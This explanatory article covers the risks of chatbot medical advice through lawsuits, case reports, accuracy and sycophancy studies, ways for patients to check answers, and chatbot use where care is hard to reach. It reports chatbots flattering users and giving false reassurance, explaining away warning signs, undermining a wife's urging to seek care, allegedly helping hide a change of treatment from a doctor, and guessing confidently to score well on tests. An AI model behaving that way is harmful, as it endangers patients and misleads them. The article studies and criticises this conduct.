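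These two medical opinions are somewhat hard to reconcile. If small clots were already causing the dizziness in early June, before he took to the recliner, then staying still did not start the problem, although it could have made it much worse. In that case, ChatGPT's main failure would be explaining away symptoms that needed investigation. The emergency staff who saw him at the start did not send him to hospital either, but they saw him only once, whereas he kept describing his symptoms to ChatGPT for five more weeks.

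According to the complaint, ChatGPT also approved taking two antidepressants together, nortriptyline and Lexapro, with little warning about side effects. Doctors sometimes combine them, but Lexapro can raise the level of nortriptyline in the blood, and nortriptyline can cause dizziness on standing. A pharmacist would probably question this combination for a man who could hardly stand up.

OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

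### Other lawsuits, and where they stand

Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* says he had followed ChatGPT's advice after months of increasingly dangerous behaviour. His parents' complaint, filed on 12 May 2026, alleges that the chatbot "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Unlike the other cases, Nelson's concerns mixing drugs for their effects rather than treating an illness.

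CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on another lawsuit, from autumn 2026, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment and that this led to a mental health crisis. Without his medical records or the full conversation, it is impossible to judge whether the advice caused the crisis or whether he turned to the chatbot because one had already begun.

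Winters and the parents of Wan and Nelson all filed their lawsuits in San Francisco. A single judge is handling the Wan case together with other California lawsuits over ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No judgment or settlement appears to have resolved any of these medical claims, including the claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence.

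### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a medical case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes the best-known poisoning. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water he was offered, and within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave. The hospital held him for psychiatric treatment.

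His blood tests gave a falsely high chloride reading because bromide, which is chemically similar, was interfering with the test. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of about 7. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and bromism, the poisoning it causes, used to be a common reason for psychiatric admissions.

As he improved, he said that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. He recovered with fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and left hospital after three weeks.

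The man was certainly poisoned, but the chatbot's part in it is much less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning uses, so the man may have received an answer about cleaning and applied it to food. In that case, the chatbot still should have asked about the intended use, but it would not have recommended bromide as a seasoning.

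Another medical report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger and colleagues, 2024), describes a patient who was treated late after relying on ChatGPT's mistaken explanation of his symptoms. He had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that is often a warning sign of a stroke.

### What the cases share

| | Wan | Winters | Bromide case |
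|---|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Over 270,000 messages | About a year, with several hundred messages of medical advice | Unknown |
| Attitude to doctors | Had a specialist, but worked around her doctors | Felt dismissed by them | Unknown |
| Warning signs explained away | Yes, in the logs | Yes, in the quoted chats | No evidence |
| Who knew | Allegedly hidden from a doctor | His wife and church knew he was ill and urged him to get care | Told his doctors only after treatment began |

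Both lawsuits for which detailed chats are public involve long use and false reassurance. A chatbot's earlier replies feed into its later ones, so an early mistake can shape weeks of answers, and sycophancy can add to the problem. Nearly all tests of chatbot triage use a single message or a short exchange, so they would miss a problem that develops over weeks.

These cases do not always involve secrecy. Winters's wife, who is a registered nurse, pressed him to get help, as did others. After the embolism, he told ChatGPT that she would make him attend the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended, and it replied that her view "may not be safe for your unique situation". Telling someone is therefore a useful safeguard only if the patient still takes that person's opinion seriously.

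In both Wan's case and the bromide poisoning, the change of treatment could impair the judgement needed to notice that it was going wrong, because seizures can leave a person confused and bromide can cause paranoia. Another person might have noticed the problem sooner.

Wan and Winters both used GPT-4o, which Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* calls "notoriously sycophantic". This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that newer models are safer, but injuries take time to reach court, so lawsuits filed in 2026 would mostly involve older models even if the newer ones were just as unsafe.

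### Cases in which a chatbot helped

Some people credit a chatbot with a diagnosis their doctors missed. The American television programme *Today* reported in 2023 on a boy named Alex, who had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. His mother entered the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place, so the cord stretches as the child grows. A neurosurgeon examined the scans, confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

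Fox News ran a story about Lauren Bannon, who said ChatGPT had saved her life by helping to detect cancer. She had swollen, stiff fingers and stomach pain. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, rather than cancer, and she asked her doctor to test her blood for it. The positive result led to a scan, which found cancer in her thyroid. Many small thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, so we can't tell from her story whether finding this one saved her life.

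In both cases a doctor checked the chatbot's suggestion before any treatment began. A wrong suggestion would probably have led to an unnecessary test and some worry. But such failures rarely reach the news, and nobody knows how many parents have taken a chatbot's suggestion of a rare disease to a specialist and learned that it was wrong, or how many children have had tests they did not need.

### Why there is no rate of harm

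A case report can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the people who received similar advice and ignored it, or followed it and were fine. It also can't show what the person would have done without a chatbot, since people stopped their medicines long before ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that about half of patients with long-term illnesses in rich countries did not take their treatment as prescribed.

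So many people use chatbots that both alarming and reassuring claims are easy to produce. If one in ten million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week came to serious harm, there would be 30 cases a week, or about 1,500 a year. The risk to each user would be tiny, but there would always be new tragedies to report. Some deaths among users would also be coincidental. Among a million adults with epilepsy who use chatbots, about 1,000 would die of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) every year even if the chatbots had no effect. A medication blood level or a full chat log is therefore far more useful for explaining a particular death than the fact that the person had used ChatGPT.

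Several organisations collect reports of harm, but none of their figures can supply a rate:

- The AI Incident Database gathers press reports, including one on Nelson's death. A case that no journalist covers is likely to be missing.
- ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking reflects expert judgement about risk rather than a count of injuries. In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrode for surgery where it could have burned the patient.
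- Poison centres record what people took and why, which would suit cases like the bromide poisoning. No national figures appear to show how often a chatbot suggested the substance.
- Court filings are public, but they cover many other subjects. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week, many of them unrelated to medical advice.

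To produce a useful estimate, researchers would have to follow a large group of people with long-term illnesses, record who changed a treatment, and compare those who consulted a chatbot with similar people who did not. They would also need to count benefits, such as a patient learning why a drug matters and continuing to take it.

### Which treatment questions need a prescriber or pharmacist

In these cases, the danger came when the person acted on the chatbot's advice. Asking a chatbot about a medicine is much less risky than using it to decide the dose.

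| A chatbot can help with | A prescriber or pharmacist should decide |
|---|---|
| What a medicine is for and how it works | Whether to start, stop, skip or change a prescribed medicine |
| Which side effects are common | Whether a new symptom is a side effect, withdrawal or an illness |
| What other treatments exist, and their usual drawbacks | Which one suits this patient |
| Which interactions to ask about | Whether to combine medicines, including supplements and products sold without a prescription |
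| What doctors consider before reducing a dose | The schedule, the checks during it and when to abandon it |
| What a leaflet's warning means | How to restart after missing several days |

Wan's worry about her speech was a good reason to see a doctor. Somebody in her position could ask a chatbot for help with that conversation:

> I have epilepsy and take lamotrigine. For two months I've had trouble finding words, and I have job interviews soon. I don't want to change anything before I speak to my neurologist. What should I write down for the appointment, and what could I ask?

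A good reply would suggest noting when the trouble began, any recent dose change, how often seizures happen, sleep patterns and other medicines. Seizures, poor sleep and stress can all affect speech and memory, so the drug may not be the cause. If the drug is the cause, the neurologist might lower the dose a little, change its timing or try another drug. Measuring the drug's level in the blood, a test Wan declined, can help with that choice.

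People who have already cut down or stopped a medicine should call their prescriber or a pharmacist the same day, say exactly what they took and when, and ask before going back to the old dose. It also helps to tell someone they live with or speak to daily which warning signs to look for. If a chatbot suggests hiding a change of treatment from a doctor, that is reason enough to stop following its advice and call the doctor.

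## Why wrong answers sound confident, and how to check them

ChatGPT's reassurances to Bowen Wan read as fluently as correct medical advice would have. Models learn fluency more easily than facts. Spelling and grammar follow consistent patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely gets them wrong, while an isolated fact such as a person's birthday follows no pattern. A chatbot could write just as fluently that it doesn't know, but several features of its training and use make that less likely.

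### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces such hallucinations to both stages of training.

In the first stage, the network learns to imitate text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the team derives a minimum error rate, roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model would be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Medicine has many more patterns than birthdays, so the rule doesn't carry over exactly. But the usual dose of a common painkiller appears in countless documents, while an interaction between a rare drug and a herbal supplement may appear in one or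 two. A correct answer about the painkiller is therefore little evidence that the chatbot will be right about the interaction.

The second stage should teach a model to admit ignorance. But developers mostly judge models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three.

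| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Share of its answers that were right | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs one | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher when only right answers count, although three-quarters of its replies were false. It falls far behind when each wrong answer loses a point. The models differ in more than how often they guess, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the difference.

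Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing is better than leaving a blank only when the model is more than 90% sure. Most patients would probably want at least that much certainty before changing the dose of a heart drug. Web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because without such a penalty a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing useful.

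### Agreeing with a false premise

A model can also give a false answer when it has the right facts. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen (paracetamol), so anyone who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol needs a correction. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 pairs of names to write requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, and gave them to five models. The team had already found that all five could match such names almost perfectly.

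GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with the false premise all 50 times, and the small model Llama3-8B did so 47 times. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21 times.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that it could refuse, and it did so 31 times. When they also prompted it to recall how the two names were related, it refused and gave the correct reason 47 times, as did GPT-4. The smaller models improved less. Llama3-8B refused far more often than before, but usually without the right explanation.

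The prompt to recall facts has limited use for patients, because anyone who knew which fact to ask about would not have made the mistake. A patient doesn't need to know the fact to tell the chatbot it may refuse, but that permission alone made little difference to the Llama models.

Developers can also train models to refuse requests based on false premises. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 such requests about cancer drugs, compared with 12 before. It also complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, so the training may have made it refuse somewhat too often. Companies have since replaced all of these models. Chen and colleagues also did not test subtler false premises, which they expect to be harder for models to resist.

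Sycophancy also occurs outside questions about drug names. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found it in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training was the likely cause. Agreement can also alarm people. If someone with an irrational fear asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a chatbot may list improbable ways it could have happened. Even if it then offers reassurance, it has already treated the fear as reasonable.

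### Building on details that do not exist

Patients mishear doctors and misspell drug names, so they may ask a chatbot about a term that means nothing. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues tested how models handle such terms. They created 300 patient cases, each with one made-up detail, and had physicians check them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail.

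The six models accepted the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A one-line caution in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%.

The researchers also changed the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. This made no significant difference, so random word choice seems to explain little of the problem. More likely, the models explain "serum neurostatin" because an explanation is a natural continuation of a case that mentions it. Shorter cases produced slightly more of these errors, perhaps because the invented detail made up more of the text.

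### The same question, asked again or asked differently

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 versions of clinical cases for measuring whether the tone of a message affects the advice when the medical facts stay the same. An LLM rewrote some of the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound unsure. Others are conversations between two LLMs, one playing the patient and the other the doctor.

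Tone can carry medical information, so a model that changes its advice when a message is reworded is not always wrong. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to "I think my chest might hurt sometimes" and "my chest hurts". *Sense and Sensitivity* therefore compares LLMs with clinicians on messages rewritten in more colourful language or without the patient's gender. It builds on work by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) on this variation in real settings. If the clinicians' advice stays the same and a model's changes, the model is probably reacting to something irrelevant.

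Chatbots give different answers even to identical messages. In April 2026, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 questions from an online medical service to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, always in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

The medical content was fairly stable. The answers added diagnoses, tests, referrals and similar items that the patient's question had not mentioned. About 65% of the items added by a pair of answers appeared in both with GPT-5.3, and 62% with GPT-5.4. The sources varied much more. GPT-5.4 cited between four and five webpages per answer on average, and only 17% to 18% of the pages cited by a pair of answers appeared in both. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because two different answers can both be right.

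Pu and colleagues also found that a model's answers depend on how people access it. Many researchers use an API, a connection for programmers that leaves out much of what the company adds to its consumer product. GPT-5.3's answers included a request for more information 54% of the time through the API, 76% in ordinary ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT's health feature. Published test results may therefore not hold for the product that patients use. The health feature also failed to switch on for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health.

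### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured the consistency of 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are easy for most people, and the test has no medical category. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often it would get all four questions in a set right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

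The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, where every answer had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

Each set contained four versions of a question. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the sets with any failure had failures on just one version. The versions differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, so a chatbot that answers one patient's question correctly may still get another patient's nearly identical question wrong.

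Most of the wrong answers contained no sign of doubt, so a confident tone did not mean that an answer was right. One LLM reviewed a sample of the wrong answers and found hedging in 19%, while a second LLM found it in 13%. By the first LLM's count, Claude models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so we can't tell from this test whether a hedge is a useful warning.

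Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the tasks where models were least accurate. Photographs of lab reports and pill packets therefore call for caution. The test probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### How often health answers are wrong

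The error rate depends heavily on what people ask. In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published a test of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in *BMJ Open*. They asked each chatbot 50 questions covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*.

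Two experts rated 19.6% of the 250 chatbot answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation Prone Health Topics* (2026). An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a member of the public to ineffective treatment or harm. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of possible replies.

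These figures come from answers collected in February 2025 to questions deliberately written to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so they do not describe everyday use of current chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the questions may have exaggerated the problem. Still, real patients do ask leading questions about unproven treatments, and the chatbots answered nearly all of the study's 250 questions confidently. They refused only two, and both refusals came from Meta AI.

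A test of newer models on patients' questions about lung and breathing problems found fewer serious mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's first answers, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 7.3% of Grok 4.1's. Major safety errors were a little more common, at 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0%. An answer can be unsafe without containing a false statement, for example by leaving out a warning sign. Each model was scored on 150 answers, so ChatGPT's 2.7% is only four answers.

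Low rates like these still add up for someone who asks often. Here is a worked example, in which the 2% error rate is an assumption:

1. Each answer has a 2% chance of containing an error, so it has a 98% chance of being free of errors.
2. If errors are independent, the chance that 50 answers are all free of errors is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%.
3. The chance of at least one error is the remaining 64%.

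Someone who asks one question a week would get 50 answers within a year. At ChatGPT-5.5's 2.7% error rate in the respiratory test, the chance of at least one error in those 50 answers would be about 74%.

Real errors are not fully independent. In an extreme case, the chatbot might be wrong every time for 2% of users and never wrong for the rest. Each of those 2% would see 50 errors, so the average would still be one per user. Long conversations probably cluster errors somewhat in this way, because an early mistake can carry over into later answers. Fewer than 64% of users may then see an error, but those who do may see the same one repeatedly.

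### Trust and warnings

Chatbots seldom point out their own limits. Pu and colleagues searched for sentences in which the model limited its own role with "I can't" or "I cannot". With GPT-5.3, these appeared in 6% of answers from ordinary ChatGPT and fewer than 1% of those from the health feature. With GPT-5.4, they appeared in about a quarter of ChatGPT's answers, so the rate can vary widely between models. The search would have missed other kinds of caution, such as advice to see a doctor.

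Many companies instead put a short notice on the screen saying that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual notice. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, and in two of the four groups they also explained how LLMs produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about trust.

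Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect, although the result was close to statistical significance.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. The confidence score was 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew less about AI trusted it more and felt more confident about when to rely on it. The cards reduced trust most in this group. People who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. The test of AI knowledge had only two questions, so these comparisons between groups are less certain than the main result.

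The warnings also affected some uses more than others. After reading the cards, people were less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship.

Lower trust is useful only if people become more careful with wrong answers while continuing to use right ones. The experiment measured attitudes immediately after the warning and did not test whether anyone could spot a false statement. The people who read cards also rated each one and wrote down their thoughts, which is far more attention than most users give a warning, so a short pop-up with the same content might have less effect.

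### Five ways to check an answer

Suppose a 61-year-old man has had a sore knee for three weeks and wants to know whether he can keep taking ibuprofen. He could ask, "It's just from running, so daily ibuprofen is fine, right?" This gives the chatbot both a diagnosis and the answer he hopes for. A more neutral version would be:

> I'm 61 and my right knee has hurt for three weeks. I run twice a week and take lisinopril for blood pressure. I've taken 400 mg of ibuprofen most days since the pain began. What could be causing it, and is it safe to keep taking the ibuprofen? Tell me if I've assumed something false, if you don't recognise a name, or if you don't know the answer.

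The experiments by Chen, Omar and their colleagues support the request to point out false assumptions and unknown names. Similar instructions greatly reduced errors in some models but did not eliminate them. Neither experiment compared a neutral question with a leading one. The final sentence may help less than it seems, since DeepSeek-V3 made up a birthday for Kalai even when told to answer only if it knew.

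The man can then ask which facts about him would change the answer. A good reply would mention kidney disease, a past stomach ulcer, heart disease and blood thinners. It should also discuss the lisinopril, because ibuprofen can make blood pressure drugs work less well and the combination can strain the kidneys. If any of these risk factors applies to him and he hadn't mentioned it, he can't rely on the first answer. This check can fail because the same model writes the list and may again leave out what it missed the first time.

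He should paste the same neutral message, without the first reply, into a new chat that is temporary or has memory turned off. This removes earlier mistakes and any hints about the answer he wants. If the two answers disagree on something important, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations, and the three birthdays show why these methods can work.

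Agreement between two answers is much weaker evidence. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models got an average of 3.1% of single answers wrong, and on 2.2% of questions they would have been wrong four times out of four. About seven in ten of their errors would therefore have been repeated in three more attempts. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version in one set of questions. Asking again until a chatbot gives the desired answer is also a mistake, because its answers vary and one of them will probably match eventually.

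If the answer cites a source, the man should open it, since many references are wrong or invented:

- *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references on intensive care for brain conditions from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 55.0% contained an error and 28.3% did not exist.
- *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific reference for 70% of the questions.

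These results show that the check is worth making, but they don't measure how well patients make it. A page can exist but not support the answer, so he needs to find the sentence that supports it and see whether it applies to him. A statement that ibuprofen is safe for short-term use in healthy adults doesn't show that it is safe to take for three weeks with lisinopril. If the source is missing or says something else, he should treat the claim as unsupported, even if the rest of the answer seems sensible.

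The last check is to ask a pharmacist, or a nurse line if the question is about symptoms. He should ask whether he can take ibuprofen with lisinopril and, as with a doctor, mention the chatbot's answer only after the pharmacist has answered. Pharmacists make mistakes too, but are less likely to make the same ones as the chatbot. They can also ask about his kidneys and look at his other prescriptions.

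The earlier arithmetic shows how much an independent check could help. Suppose a pharmacist reviewed all 50 answers and caught 90% of the errors (an invented figure). The rate of uncaught errors would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one uncaught error in 50 answers would fall from 64% to about 10%. Few people would ask a pharmacist 50 times a year, so it makes sense to ask about the answers that would change what they take or whether they seek care.

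## Using a chatbot when a doctor is hard to reach

People can check a chatbot's answer with a professional only if they can reach one. Someone who has no insurance, or who lives two hours from the nearest clinic, may have only a web search or a relative's opinion, or may wait. Many defenders of medical chatbots say the chatbots should be compared with these alternatives. They argue that a chatbot's advice can be worse than a doctor's and still be useful, as long as it improves on what the person would otherwise have done.

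### The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing

Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, argues in Scientific American that using an LLM is "better than nothing" when a doctor is hard to reach. She describes the access problem as "at crisis level" and says LLMs should be compared with the care people can actually get, which may be no care at all.

The argument for using a chatbot is strongest when it rests on how the chatbot changes what people do, rather than on how accurate it is. Suppose a man without insurance has a swollen, painful calf and plans to take a painkiller and wait. If a chatbot mentions a blood clot and he gets the leg scanned, the scan may save his life. If it wrongly blames a pulled muscle, he does what he already planned to do, so the mistake does little harm unless it makes him wait longer. The same mistake could be disastrous for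 a woman who was about to call her doctor if it persuades her not to.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reports the case of a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision. Her family blamed tiredness. Her daughter in San Francisco described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it very high and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this story, so it can't show how often such outcomes occur.

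People often go without professional help. King's College London's *Belief that NHS will be there for people when they need it* reports that 40% of people who decided against contacting their GP (family doctor) looked after themselves at home. Others asked friends, family or a pharmacist, or went online.

The case for using a chatbot is weaker when the alternative is a web search. In the Oxford trial, people who used their usual sources named relevant conditions more often than chatbot users did, and chose the right care about equally often. But everyone in the trial could use some source of help, so it did not test whether a chatbot is better than no help.

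People may also treat chatbot advice differently from health information they find elsewhere online. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of the chatbot users followed the advice and 19% cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Following the advice less often gives some protection against mistakes, though checking it less often reduces that protection. Neither difference is very certain, because only 63 people had used chatbots.

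A chatbot is also limited to giving advice. It may correctly identify a likely bladder infection, but the patient still needs somebody to prescribe an antibiotic. When a doctor is hard to reach, a chatbot is therefore most useful for problems that people can manage at home, and for deciding whether a long or expensive trip is necessary.

### Who uses chatbots because care is hard to get

In KFF's March poll, 19% of the people who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The two groups may overlap. Users made up 32% of adults, so about 6% of all American adults had used AI for health information with cost as a major reason.

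Young and poor users had these problems most often. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. The poll included few users in each of these groups, so the figures are rough.

Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a larger survey of more than 5,500 adults, which Gallup carried out in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit and 16% because they could not access a provider. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of those in households earning under $24,000, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. According to PBS, about three in ten did not want to pay for a visit, roughly twice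 the share who said they could not.

CBS News' *Less than half of Americans can afford quality healthcare, Gallup finds* reports that the share of U.S. adults who could afford care and prescriptions fell from 61% in 2022 to 49%.

Long waits lead some people to use chatbots even where seeing a doctor is free. Patient Safety Learning reports that in a March 2026 poll of about 2,000 British adults, 15% had used chatbots for health advice instead of seeing their GP, and one in four of these did so because of long waits in the National Health Service. Convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%) were more common reasons, according to Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor* (2026).

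OpenAI's data on closing hours and distance are harder to interpret. The company found that seven in ten US health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm, but it did not make clear whether weekends counted as closed. For somebody awake 16 hours a day, clinics are closed for about 60% of waking hours if weekends count and 44% if they don't. The 70% figure could therefore reflect either a modest or a strong preference for asking when clinics are closed. People also have more free time after work, so some may ask then even if they would not have called a doctor during the day. Gallup's finding is more direct, since about four in ten recent users said they wanted help outside business hours.

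OpenAI reported an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. However, its state-by-state counts, which it labels as one month's messages, add up to only about 555,000, so one of the two time periods is probably wrong. Even in Wyoming, the state with the highest rate, only about 4% of health messages came from hospital deserts. Most American users are therefore not far from a hospital, though they may not be able to afford it or it may lack the specialist they need.

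According to OpenAI's document, an average of ten rural American hospitals a year have closed or stopped admitting patients overnight since 2010. The advisory firm Chartis, cited in the same document, considers more than 400 others vulnerable to closure. Shortages of care are far worse in poorer countries. The World Health Organization projects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

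### Better-off people use chatbots more

In the United States, the people with the least access to care are not the ones who use chatbots most, which suggests that chatbots do not mainly fill gaps in care. Yam reports that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and that 44% of college graduates do, compared with 23% of people whose education ended at high school or earlier. KFF found no difference between insured and uninsured adults in using AI for physical health. For mental health, 30% of uninsured adults had used it, compared with 14% of insured adults, though uninsured people are also younger on average.

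Income still strongly affects why people use chatbots. Combining Pew's figures on use with Gallup's on inability to pay suggests that roughly 9% of lower-income adults use chatbots partly because they can't pay for a doctor, compared with 1% of upper-income adults. This estimate is crude because the pollsters defined both income and use differently. But it shows how chatbots can matter more to poor people as a substitute for care, even though rich people use them more.

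### Chatbot use as a sign of failing access

Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the commentary "Why patients ask the chatbot first" in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026. He thinks warnings about chatbots' mistakes are correct but leave out why people want to use them. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) says the commentary treats reliance on chatbots as a sign of failing access to care rather than a preference for technology.

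Shpiner argues that trust depends on practical things, such as whether a patient can get an appointment and how quickly the practice answers a message. Gallup's survey fits this to some extent, since 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. In a 50-state survey cited in Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, 71.5% of American adults trusted doctors and hospitals a lot in April 2020, but only 40.1% did by January 2024. Most of that decline came before chatbots were widely used for health, so they can't be its main cause.

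In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, points to waits of months for a specialist and bills of hundreds of dollars per visit. Nicole Lamoureaux, who heads the US association of free clinics, told TechTarget that the use of AI shows "there's a broken healthcare system". She expects more people to lose insurance as subsidies lapse and rules change for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

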